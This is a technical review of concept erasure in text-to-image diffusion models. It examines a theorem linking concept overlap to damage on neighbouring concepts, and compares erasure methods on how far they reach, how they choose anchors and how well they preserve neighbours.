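Erasing a concept can leave variants of it in place or damage neighbouring concepts, depending on how far the erasure spreads. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that better methods can't fix both problems, because both come from concepts overlapping inside the model. They support this with a theorem and a comparison of thirteen methods, and conclude that perfect erasure is the wrong goal for a concept that overlaps with others.

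### Overlap as a share of a region

Wang and colleagues treat each concept as a region of the model's activation space. They take the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, at step 25 of 50, and average it over the image, so that every prompt gives one point. The region for "horse" contains the points of all prompts whose images show a horse. They thicken each region by a radius $\rho$ so that scattered points take up some volume. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's thickened region that other concepts' thickened regions also cover:

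$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_{\text{target}} \cap \bigcup R_{\text{other}}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_{\text{target}}\right)}$$

The researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples, because nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions. They run the same 50 prompt templates for the target and for ten candidate neighbours, and keep the candidates whose average activation is close to the target's. They then count how many of the target's 50 points have a neighbour's point within the median distance between pairs of the target's points. The resulting estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

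The absolute values vary widely with the step. The estimate for castle is 0.77 at step 10, almost the same as for cat, but 0.20 at step 40. The ranking of concepts changes much less, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking.

### The bound

Two more quantities describe an erasure, and both would be zero in an ideal one. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the erased model still generates the target. The second, $\gamma$, is an upper bound on the average distance that the erasure moves the activations of prompts for other concepts.

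The theorem needs two assumptions about how activations relate to images:

- **Smoothness.** If an activation moves by a distance $d$, the probability that the image shows the target changes by at most $L \times d$, where $L$ is a constant.
- **Minimum displacement.** Any successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$.

Take a prompt that always produced a horse and now does so with probability $\varepsilon$ at most. By smoothness, its activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, and Wang and colleagues infer that the prompts for those concepts move as well. Averaged over all other concepts, the movement would then be at least $\kappa$ times that distance:

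$$\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

To estimate $L$, they compared pairs of prompts, replacing "horse" with "stallion", "pony" or "castle", or moving the horse from a field to a beach. In no pair did the probability of showing the concept change by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. With $L = 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, every horse activation has to move by at least $0.95/0.174 \approx 5.5$ units. The bound for other concepts is then

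$$\text{horse: } 0.81 \times 5.46 \approx 4.4 \qquad\qquad \text{castle: } 0.27 \times 5.46 \approx 1.5$$

If the erased model is still allowed to draw a horse half the time, the figure for horse falls to 2.3. For comparison, Wang and colleagues measured how far prompts actually moved after erasing "horse" with TRUST, a method that fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target. Horse prompts moved by 15.8 units, prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and prompts for castles and cars by 3.1.

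### Thirteen methods compared

The researchers erased each of their five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated about 200 images for each of four families of prompts. Direct prompts name the target. Indirect prompts leave out its name but use words that often accompany it in captions, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for horse. The other two families name neighbouring concepts and unrelated controls, such as a cactus. CLIP gave each image one of 65 labels.

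The table gives averages over the five targets, in per cent. Neighbour preservation is the model's accuracy on neighbours after erasure relative to its accuracy on them before. The SEOT method adjusts the text embedding during generation.

| Method | Target absent when named | Target present under indirect prompts | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
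| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

The unedited model generated the target for 58.7% of the indirect prompts. STEREO's results for the five targets average 98.5%, not the 99.8% in the paper's summary table, but the difference barely affects the conclusion.

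None of the thirteen methods combined more than 90% erasure with more than 80% neighbour preservation. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% erasure and 76.4% preservation. The damage was mostly confined to neighbours, since twelve of the methods kept over 85% of the model's accuracy on controls.

For single targets, three results did pass both thresholds. SEOT and AdvUnlearn passed on castle, and ESD passed on snake, one of five targets that Wang and colleagues later added and tested with four methods. Castle and snake have the lowest $\kappa$ of the ten targets. Wang and colleagues therefore propose estimating $\kappa$ before an erasure to find out which targets a developer can erase cleanly.

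Damage to neighbouring concepts also depends heavily on the method. RECE, Safe Latent Diffusion, STEREO and CPE, a method that adds small trained gates to cross-attention, all averaged at least 99.4% erasure, but their average neighbour preservation ranged from 18.0% for STEREO to 71.9% for CPE. The overlap was the same for all four, so it can't explain that 54-point difference. Any unavoidable loss is therefore much smaller than the damage STEREO caused.

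### Why STEREO reaches so far

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) aims to stop attackers who feed a model arbitrary embeddings instead of words. Its first stage alternates between erasing the target concept and searching for an embedding that brings it back, adding each new embedding to a list. The second stage fine-tunes the original model once, steering it towards an anchor concept and away from everything on the list.

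It is not surprising that STEREO's erasure reaches sub-types, since a search for embeddings that revive "dog" can easily end at one that draws labradors. When Wang and colleagues measured activations after erasing "horse" with six methods, only STEREO moved them further for neighbouring concepts than for horse prompts.

Measures of general quality reveal little about damage to neighbouring concepts. MBZUAI's *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer*, an article from a university where several of STEREO's designers work, gives the changes in CLIP score and FID as 1.99 and 0.81 and calls them small. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur compared 15 methods under several attacks and found that STEREO had one of the best balances between robustness and utility, but they measured utility with FID. In tests on particular objects, *ActErase* (2026) found that STEREO removes target objects thoroughly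 but seriously impairs others.

### Sub-types counted as neighbours

STEREO's neighbour preservation falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the theorem. But many of these neighbours are kinds of the target concept, which a thorough erasure ought to remove. The paper does not separate them from the other neighbours, so the fourth column below does, using ordinary word meanings and taking "cat" to mean the domestic cat.

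| Target | $\kappa$ | Neighbours in the test | Kinds of the target | STEREO's neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0 of 6 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 1 of 5 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 4 of 7 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 4 of 5 | 13.8% |
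| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 5 of 5 | 1.8% |

All five neighbours of "dog" are kinds of dog, so a score of 1.8% means that STEREO erased dogs almost completely. The test doesn't measure whether it harmed wolves or foxes. The share of neighbours that are sub-types rises down the table in the same order as $\kappa$, so it would explain the falling scores equally well. Counting "keep" as a sub-type of "castle", since a keep is arguably part of one, wouldn't change the order.

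The same problem affects $\kappa$. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the points for horse, and adding the other six neighbours raises the figure only to 81%. Among the animals that aren't horses, donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. Without the sub-types, $\kappa$ for horse would therefore lie between 0.41 and 0.81, depending on how much these three overlap. Genuine neighbours still overlap with horses, though perhaps by only half the published figure.

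STEREO did serious harm to animals that are not cats or horses. Even if it had removed every kitten, the other four neighbours of "cat" would average only 34.5%. Even if it had removed every pony, mare, stallion and foal, donkeys, zebras and mules would average only 34.3%. These are the highest averages the published scores allow, and both are close to castle's 32.0%. However, the harm to these genuine neighbours may not have increased with $\kappa$.

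Wang and colleagues added five targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) to check that the trend does not depend on castle alone. Across these targets, $\kappa$ rises from 0.37 for snake to 0.83 for car. STEREO's scores fell from 25.1% for snake to 16.0% for car, though not at every step, and the average over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Nearly all the neighbours here are sub-types, so a changing share of sub-types is less likely to explain the trend. But this also means the scores measure how well an erasure reaches sub-types rather than how much it harms neighbours. ESD counts as having erased "snake" cleanly because it kept 81% of the accuracy on cobras, pythons and other snakes, even though this erasure failed for a user who wanted no snakes.

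SAFREE's result has a related problem. Its list of phrases to suppress included sub-breeds, so the test may penalise it for suppressing what it was told to suppress. However, it is not always easy to decide which concepts an erasure should cover. The decision is simpler for "horse" and "mare", since every mare is a horse, than for two painters with similar styles. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and note that there is no agreed answer for even an ideal method to aim for.

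### From overlap to damage

The theorem is meant to apply to any erasure method, whichever neighbours the test uses, but its proof also has gaps. The objections below follow from the paper's definitions and data, not from any published critique.

The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. The proof connecting them therefore depends on what share of those prompts falls in the overlap. An appendix adds an assumption, called mass-volume regularity, under which this share is at least $\kappa$. Wang and colleagues write that the assumption holds when each concept's prompts spread roughly evenly over its region.

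Spreading prompts evenly does not produce that result. Suppose the target's region has a volume of 1, other concepts cover 0.8 of it, and their regions total 100 in volume. Then $\kappa$ is 0.8, but evenly spread prompts for other concepts land in the overlap only 0.8% of the time. The same problem arises with the paper's own vocabulary, which contains 64 concepts besides horse, seven of which are neighbours. Wang and colleagues consider the overlap with the rest negligible, so even if every neighbour prompt fell inside the horse region, the share would be $7/64$, or 11%, whereas the assumption requires 81%. Using 11% in the worked case lowers the bound from 4.4 to about 0.6.

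Averaging only over neighbours would help, but a neighbour can cover the target without the target covering the neighbour. If we erase "beagle" and the only other concept is "dog", the dog region might cover the whole beagle region, which makes $\kappa$ equal to 1, even though few dog prompts produce anything like a beagle. The proof depends on the share of dog prompts that fall inside the beagle region, which $\kappa$ doesn't measure.

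Thickening the regions causes a deeper problem. If one prompt always produces a horse and a donkey prompt never does, the probability of a horse differs by 1 between them, so by smoothness their activations must be at least $1/L \approx 5.7$ units apart. Two concepts that never appear together therefore can't share any activations of this kind, and their regions overlap only because of the added radius.

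Erasure does not force points in the added margin to move as far as the horses do. If a prompt's activation lies at a distance $r$ from a certain horse, smoothness requires it to move by only

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} - r$$

This falls to zero before $r$ reaches the distance of a donkey prompt that never produces a horse. The proof extends the full minimum displacement to the whole thickened region "by continuity", but a continuous quantity can fall to zero over a distance. Without that step, the assumptions force displacement only for prompts that sometimes produced the target before the erasure, and a thorough erasure should displace those prompts.

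Movement is also not the same as damage. Smoothness limits how much an image can change when its activation moves, but it doesn't require the image to change. Wang and colleagues' measurements after erasing "dog" and "castle" illustrate this:

| Erasure | Average movement of neighbours | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| Dog, STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
| Castle, ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
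| Castle, STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |

For castle, the method that moved the neighbours less did much more damage. These distances come from a later layer and are not averaged over the image, so they cannot be compared with the 5.5 units in the worked case.

Wang and colleagues use the same measurements to test the bound directly. For each target, they calculate the $L$ that would put STEREO exactly on the bound, and the values all fall between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But they take $\kappa$ from the middle layer and movement from the later one, where $\kappa$ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. Repeating the calculation with $\kappa$ and movement from the same layer gives values of $L$ from 0.0015 to 0.0050, more than a threefold range.

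Erasing "horse" with each of the six methods tested changed images of ponies, donkeys and deer more than images of castles and cars. Methods that act through shared activations, which include nearly all those in use, evidently tend to disturb nearby concepts. The data do not prove that every erasure must do so, or establish how much of the disturbance is necessary.

### SDXL and FLUX

The SDXL test used one method, ESD-x, and three targets. Neighbour preservation was 90.9% for cat ($\kappa = 0.65$), 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). Preservation fell as $\kappa$ rose, as the theorem predicts. Castle's $\kappa$ was only 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so overlap depends on the model as well as the concept.

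Three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the neighbours of "dog" are again likely to include breeds. The results also weaken the claim that strong erasure and good preservation are incompatible. ESD removed the cat from 99% of direct prompts and the castle from 91%, so both erasures pass the 90% and 80% thresholds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no method had passed both thresholds for any target with a $\kappa$ of 0.52 or more. But Wang and colleagues give no indirect-recovery figures for SDXL, so these erasures may be narrow.

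On FLUX.1-schnell, whose network processes text and image together, ESD did far more harm to neighbours:

| Target | Target absent when named | Neighbour preservation | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 78% | 35.6% | 96.9% |
| Cat | 83% | 37.8% | 95.3% |
| Castle | 85% | 40.5% | 98.9% |

The damage is again selective, but nobody yet knows whether it follows $\kappa$, because FLUX has no layer that corresponds to the one used before. A substitute measure gave values near 1 for every target, but also for a pair as unrelated as an aeroplane and a teapot. FLUX's T5 text encoder showed no overlap for any of the five original targets, so the problem need not begin in the text embeddings.

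*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a preliminary test on FLUX in which its method removed Mickey Mouse and kept Donald Duck, while ESD noticeably changed Donald and UCE failed to remove Mickey. This is a small selection of examples, but it suggests that the damage ESD does to neighbouring concepts is avoidable in FLUX.

### Damage to composition

Erasure can also affect prompts far from the target. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had removed nudity. They used harmless prompts that combine several requirements, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". A model fails if it leaves out the dog or makes it green.

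The table shows some of the 17 versions. The second column gives the share of 200 I2P prompts for which the erased model avoided nudity. The third gives the change in the average score on T2I-CompBench++, which tests colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and other relations. For the last column, the researchers rewrote the I2P prompts to remove the nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", and measured how well the images matched the new prompts.

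| Method | Nudity avoided | Change in composition score | Change on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −7.8% | −12.1% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in their abstract, but later call the damage "neither uniform nor inevitable". The table fits the second description better. The most destructive methods avoided nudity completely. ResAlign-u, a version of ResAlign designed to preserve the model's other abilities, did too, but its composition score barely fell. MACE avoided less nudity than ACE and did more damage by both measures.

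ACE does perform worse on prompts close to the target. Its average composition score stayed the same, but it did 15% worse on the rewritten prompts, which are the originals with only the nudity removed. A test limited to unrelated concepts, such as bananas and dogs, would have missed this drop.

Erasure damaged relations between objects more than the objects themselves. On a second benchmark, GenEval, ESD lowered the score for one-object prompts only slightly, from 92.5% to 90.3%, but lowered the score for two-object prompts from 35.1% to 24.0%. Even UCE lowered the two-object score to 26.8%. ACE again stayed close to the original, at 34.3%.

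Some methods probably damage parts of the model that it uses for every image, since an overlap between regions for similar concepts does not explain why removing nudity affects the position of a banana. These results are evidence that forceful erasure often harms unrelated outputs, but they provide little evidence about whether wider erasure does, because the 200 nudity prompts did not include attacks or a systematic set of indirect descriptions.

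### Harmless things that appear with the target

Images of an erased concept usually contain other things too. Kim and colleagues studied the harmless ones, such as the person in a nude picture, the stars in a Van Gogh landscape and the fresh water around a tench (a kind of fish). After each erasure, they prompted for the harmless concept by name and used CLIP to match each image to either that concept or one of 80 everyday object labels. The CARE score is the fraction of images that CLIP matched to the prompted concept.

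| Erased concept | Companion | Unedited model | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | ReCARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | person | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Van Gogh's style | stars | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Tench | freshwater | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

ReCARE, Kim and colleagues' own method, collects words that CLIP associates with images of the target and discards those that are too close to the target, such as "naked", or irrelevant to it. It then trains the model to preserve its responses to the remaining words.

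ReCARE reuses STEREO's search for embeddings that revive the target. Both methods eliminated all three targets under ordinary prompts. Against an attack that learns a new embedding from example images, ReCARE produced nudity in 11% of images and STEREO in 20%. The rates for Van Gogh's style were 6% for ReCARE and 4% for STEREO, and for tench they were 0.4% and 3.6%. ReCARE therefore suppressed the targets about as widely as STEREO, or more widely, and left the companion concepts almost intact. Because the two methods share the search, STEREO's loss of people came from how it uses the embeddings it finds.

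The scores need careful interpretation. STEREO still drew human figures after erasing nudity, but so poorly that CLIP often failed to recognise them. Each score also covers only one companion, which is probably among the words that ReCARE trains on. Kim and colleagues reported that the ranking of methods stayed stable when they replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, but for nudity AdvUnlearn rose from second-lowest to the top with 0.80, above even the unedited model. However, human counts of the companions correlated strongly with the CLIP-based scores (0.905).

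People and nudity are easier to separate than horses and donkeys, because most pictures of people contain no nudity and a method can learn from the difference. ReCARE is therefore a counterexample to the claim that robust erasure must also remove concepts that often appear with the target, but it does not show whether robust erasure can spare concepts that closely resemble the target.

### An unavoidable limit or a shortcoming of present methods?

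For one class of methods, a mathematical limit does exist. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, the paper that introduced CPE, analyse edits that add a fixed change $\Delta W$ to a cross-attention matrix, as UCE does. They model the token embeddings of other concepts as clusters around centres $\mu_r$. If all the clusters have the same spread $\sigma^2$ and cluster $r$ contains a share $\pi_r$ of the tokens, the expected squared change in the output for one token is

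$$\sigma^2\,\|\Delta W\|^2 + \sum_r \pi_r\,\|\Delta W \mu_r\|^2$$

An edit can make the second term zero by leaving every centre unchanged, but the first term stays above zero as long as the embeddings scatter in all directions around their centres. A larger edit disturbs other concepts more.

This limit disappears if the change depends on the prompt. Lee and colleagues show that a perfect gate, which applies $\Delta W$ only to prompts for the target, would leave all other prompts untouched. They concede that finding such a gate is infeasible, and CPE's learned version still lost 28% of neighbour accuracy in Wang and colleagues' test. Better training could improve the gate, however, and the analysis of linear edits does not rule that out.

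*SuMa* (2025) maps each target concept onto a similar reference concept, such as a garbage truck onto a semi-trailer truck, and claims that this erases narrow concepts completely without making the model less useful.

Comparing existing methods can't prove that wider erasure must damage neighbouring concepts, however many of them fail, because the next method might succeed. A single method that erased widely without this damage would disprove the claim. For "horse", it would have to remove mares, foals and the horses in racetrack scenes while leaving donkeys, zebras and mules as recognisable and as well drawn as before. It would also have to work on other targets with a high $\kappa$, and a serious search would have to find no prompts that bring the target back. None of the methods described here has passed such a test.

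Researchers could partly answer this question with existing erased models by scoring sub-types and genuine neighbours separately, then recalculating $\kappa$ using only the genuine neighbours. If methods with equal reach still did more harm where the corrected $\kappa$ was higher, the case for a structural limit would be much stronger. Researchers could also test the missing step in the proof directly, by counting how many donkey prompts have activations inside the horse region and checking whether the images from those prompts degrade most.

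Training a model from scratch on pictures without horses would test whether editing is the obstacle. If that model drew good donkeys but could not produce a horse from any description, it would show that a network can meet both demands, and the remaining problem would be how to reach such a network from a finished model. Its activations would differ greatly from the original model's, so $\gamma$ would be large even though it drew donkeys well. If it still assembled horses from donkeys, zebras and riders, the limit would be the overlap between the concepts themselves.

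## Choosing anchors and protecting neighbours

A designer can change how far an erasure reaches mainly by choosing the anchor that replaces the target and the concepts that the edit has to leave alone. In UCE's formula, an anchor closer to the target shortens every shift, while protected concepts change the fraction of the target-to-anchor distance that each phrase moves. Both choices make a large difference in practice, even if some damage may be unavoidable.

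### Seven anchors for the same target

Bui and colleagues erased one concept from each of the five groups in their 25-concept impact graph. They repeated each erasure with seven anchors: a synonym, two related concepts, the category name, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Synonym anchors did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least. Using "waste collection vehicle" as the anchor for "garbage truck" trains the model to keep drawing garbage trucks. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the anchors that erased the target well, related concepts, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", preserved other concepts best in all five groups.

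Category names worked less well as anchors than related concepts did. Replacing "English springer" with "dog" still lowered the detection rates of related breeds. Erasure was also slightly weaker with category names. Bui and colleagues report 83% for "garbage truck" with the anchor "truck", 91% for "French horn" with "musical instrument horn" and 78% for "cassette player" with "audio device". They call the loss of erasure small, so these figures are presumably reductions in the detection rate, not the rate that remained.

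An anchor closer to the target doesn't always protect similar concepts better. In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) erased "Welsh springer spaniel" with Concept Ablation, a method that fine-tunes a model to treat the target as the anchor. Changing the anchor from "dog" to "English springer" improved the erasure but lowered average accuracy on five similar breeds from 66.7% to 61.4%. The English springer is one of those five breeds, so the edit may have damaged the anchor too. This result covers only one target, and the drop is modest.

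### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the method of Bui and colleagues, searches for the anchor during training. With $e$ for the target and $a$ for the anchor, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{a}\;\Big[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(e) - \epsilon^*(a)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(a) - \epsilon^*(a)\|^2\,\Big]$$

where $\epsilon^*$ is the original model's noise prediction and $\lambda$ is 1. Training changes the weights $\theta$ to make both terms small. A small first term means that the model treats the target like the anchor, and a small second term means that it still treats the anchor as before.

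The search for the anchor pushes the same two terms up. Raising the first term rules out synonyms, whose predictions are too similar to the target's. Raising the second favours concepts that the edit has already changed a lot, and because erasure is local, these are probably close to the target. Here is an invented example for "garbage truck", partway through training:

| Candidate anchor | First term | Second term | Sum |
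|---|---|---|---|
| Waste collection vehicle | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Moving van | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Golf ball | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The formula selects "moving van", but it would have selected "golf ball" if the edit had changed "moving van" by only 0.05, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a close anchor. At the first update, the second term is zero for every candidate because the edited model is still identical to the original. AGE also restricts the search to the 100 candidates whose text embeddings are closest to the target's. The anchor can be a mixture of several candidates, which lets the search adjust it gradually with gradient steps.

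In the main test, Bui and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes at once and kept the other five, using four splits. They also used synonyms to prompt for the same classes. The table gives the percentage of images for which a classifier had the class among its top five predictions.

| Method | Erased class, by name | Erased class, by synonym | Kept class, by name | Kept class, by synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
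| Unedited model | 97.6 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| ESD | 11.1 | 18.4 | 56.1 | 62.8 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.8 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| MACE | 2.4 | 15.3 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 3.2 | 32.6 | 66.5 | 80.3 |
| AGE | 4.3 | 37.7 | 95.6 | 90.0 |

AGE preserved the kept classes almost perfectly, but it was the worst of the five methods at erasing synonyms. More than a third of the images generated from synonym prompts still showed the erased class. Its advantage in preservation therefore comes partly from narrower erasure. A test using only the class names would not have shown this. The kept classes are mostly unlike the erased ones, so this test contains few real neighbours.

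The larger experiment that erased all 25 concepts at once did include neighbours and showed the same pattern. AGE kept the average detection rate of 75 other concepts at 92%, compared with 72% for ESD. But the erased concepts still appeared in 34% of the images AGE generated for them, compared with 22% for ESD.

The list of candidate anchors matters as much as the formula. For one set of five classes, Bui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that resemble each target. The search then replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the classifier still detected the erased classes in 58% of images. When they used the ImageNet class names as candidates instead, that figure fell to 6.5%, while detection of the kept classes fell only from 96.5% to 94.4%.

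### Sibling concepts

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to define in advance how far an anchor should be from the target. Their candidate anchors are siblings of the target, meaning concepts in the same parent category that don't share the target's defining features. For example, another breed of dog is a sibling of "corgi".

One study compared sibling concepts with four other kinds of anchor on ten targets, keeping the erasure method fixed. Anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least. Unrelated anchors suppressed it more but did the most damage, both to neighbours and to a wider pool of concepts. Siblings had the best average on a score that multiplies suppression, capped at a sufficient level, by the share of other content that survives.

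SELECT, the resulting method, works in four steps before any erasure takes place:

1. A language model proposes siblings of the target.
2. A second language model, trained to fill in missing words, estimates how strongly each candidate suggests words associated with the target. For "blood", such words include "red", "wound" and "stain". SELECT keeps the candidates with the weakest associations.
3. SELECT puts each remaining candidate into prompts written for the target and measures how natural the result reads. The most natural candidate becomes the anchor.
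4. The best of the other siblings go on the list of concepts to protect.

An existing method then carries out the erasure. Zhang and colleagues tested SELECT with SPEED on nine objects and characters, including a cat, a banana and Spider-Man. The next table gives the average percentage of images that CLIP assigned to the prompted concept. Before erasure, the figures were 98% for the targets and 95% for their synonyms and variants.

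| Anchor | Target | Synonyms and variants | Neighbours | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| Fixed general concept | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

These results suggest that an erasure can reach other names for a target without damaging its neighbours more. SELECT reports scores for both, which few methods do. But it groups synonyms and variants in one column, so the survival rate for sub-types alone could be higher than 7.6%. Results also vary between targets, and synonyms for "garbage truck" still produced a garbage truck in 22% of images.

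The fixed anchors were also a weak baseline. The general ones included "sky" and "ground", and SPEED left the cat recognisable in 92% of images when it used them. SELECT changes both the anchor and the protected list, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Its advantage was smaller with celebrities, where the fixed anchor was "a person". With MACE as the erasure method, SELECT reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6% but preserved others slightly less, and its combined score was a point lower.

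The choice of anchor may matter most for broad concepts. Zhang and colleagues copied one edited cross-attention layer at a time into the original model to find out which layers caused an erasure. Erasing "dog" had an effect spread over more layers than erasing "corgi" did, and its success varied more with the anchor. Across 300 concepts, erasures that were spread over more layers also tended to be more sensitive to the anchor, although this correlation doesn't show that the spread causes the sensitivity.

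### FADE: training on the nearest classes

FADE, the method of Thakral and colleagues, protects neighbours during fine-tuning. It first generates images of every class in a dataset, averages their CLIP image features and picks the five classes closest to the target. Thakral and colleagues call these the adjacency set. FADE then trains small add-on matrices with a weighted sum of three losses:

- The **erasing loss** moves the model's prediction for the target away from the original one, until it is closer to the neighbours' predictions by a set margin.
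- The **guidance loss** pulls the prediction for the target towards that for a neutral concept.
- The **adjacency loss** keeps the predictions for the five neighbours unchanged.

Thakral and colleagues erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds, one at a time. Averaged over the nine targets, the results were:

| Method | Target removed | Accuracy on the five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
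| ESD | 100% | 21% |
| UCE | 99% | 45% |
| Concept Ablation | 63% | 69% |
| SPM | 70% | 78% |
| FADE | 100% | 93% |

FADE has an advantage on this test because it trains on the same five neighbours that the test measures. But Thakral and colleagues also tested the 95 next-closest classes, and accuracy on those stayed above 75%. Protecting a few close neighbours evidently helps others too.

The three losses also depend on each other. Leaving out the adjacency loss when erasing the Welsh springer spaniel lowered accuracy on neighbours from 93% to 80% and removal of the target from almost 100% to 25%. Thakral and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the loss helps retention, but in this test it mattered even more for erasure.

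People found far less erasure than the classifier scores indicated. Forty participants looked at real examples of the classes, then judged 81 images each. They found that FADE removed the target in 52% of images and kept the neighbours in 70%. Some of this gap may arise because similar breeds and birds are hard to tell apart, and the participants may not have been experts. The gap still casts doubt on the near-perfect classifier scores.

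Erasure can also make prompts for neighbouring concepts produce the wrong subject when the concepts' names contain ordinary words. After ESD had erased "blanket flower", the prompt "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" produced a man. FADE avoided such mistakes.

Thakral and colleagues report no separate scores for paraphrases or sub-types of the target. They used Ring-A-Bell to search for prompts that make the model generate the target again, and these succeeded in 21% of cases for dogs, 5% for birds and 1% for flowers, but such optimised prompts test a different weakness from ordinary descriptions.

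### HOSE: protecting directions instead of concepts

Like SPEED, Hierarchical Orthogonal Subspace Erasure (*HOSE*; Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves for new cross-attention weights and permits only changes that barely affect a protected set, such as a sample of COCO captions. It finds the directions in which the protected embeddings vary most and keeps the edit out of them. "Hierarchical" refers to the order of layers in the U-Net, not to a tree of concepts.

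A threshold determines how many directions stay off limits. HOSE sets it strictly in shallow layers, which mostly handle textures and edges, and more loosely in deep layers, which handle more specific content. In tests targeting nudity and violence, NudeNet detected 560 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model. It detected 178 with the strict threshold in every layer and 54 with the loose one, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.20 to 25.25. HOSE's mixture gave 116 detections and a score of 26.12. SPEED gave 109 and 25.98, so varying the threshold by layer brings only a small gain.

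For objects, Wei and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes one at a time. The detection rate fell by 97 points for "parachute", 90 for "church" and 83 for "English springer", but only 64 for "tench" and 56 for "cassette player". Erasing "tench" also lowered the detection rates for churches and cassette players by 11 points each. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 images per class, so 11 points would be four images. The five classes have little in common, so the test measures general damage rather than damage to neighbours. It also has no separate score for sub-types or paraphrases.

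### A region of the image or a region of concept space

Some papers call an erasure local when it changes only part of the picture. If a prompt names two celebrities and one has been erased, a spatially local method replaces that person and leaves the other person and the background alone. Locality in concept space instead concerns how the erasure affects other prompts. An edit that erases poodles could leave the background of every poodle picture intact and still make the model worse at generating beagles.

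Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, aim for both with a method called NLCE. It needs no training and has three stages:

1. **Changing the text representation.** NLCE removes the directions that the target's tokens span and adds back the part that overlaps with its neighbours. It finds the neighbours among Wikipedia titles, filters out abstract and obscure ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity in CLIP.
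2. **Locating what is left.** At each denoising step, a first pass through the U-Net records where in the image the remaining target tokens get attention. A second pass reduces their attention there.
3. **Clearing those places.** Where the recorded attention is above a threshold, NLCE sets the U-Net's internal features to zero.

The first stage works in concept space and the other two in the image. If $P_F$ projects onto the target's directions and $P_N$ onto the neighbours', the first stage applies

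$$P = (I - \beta P_F) + \gamma\,P_N P_F$$

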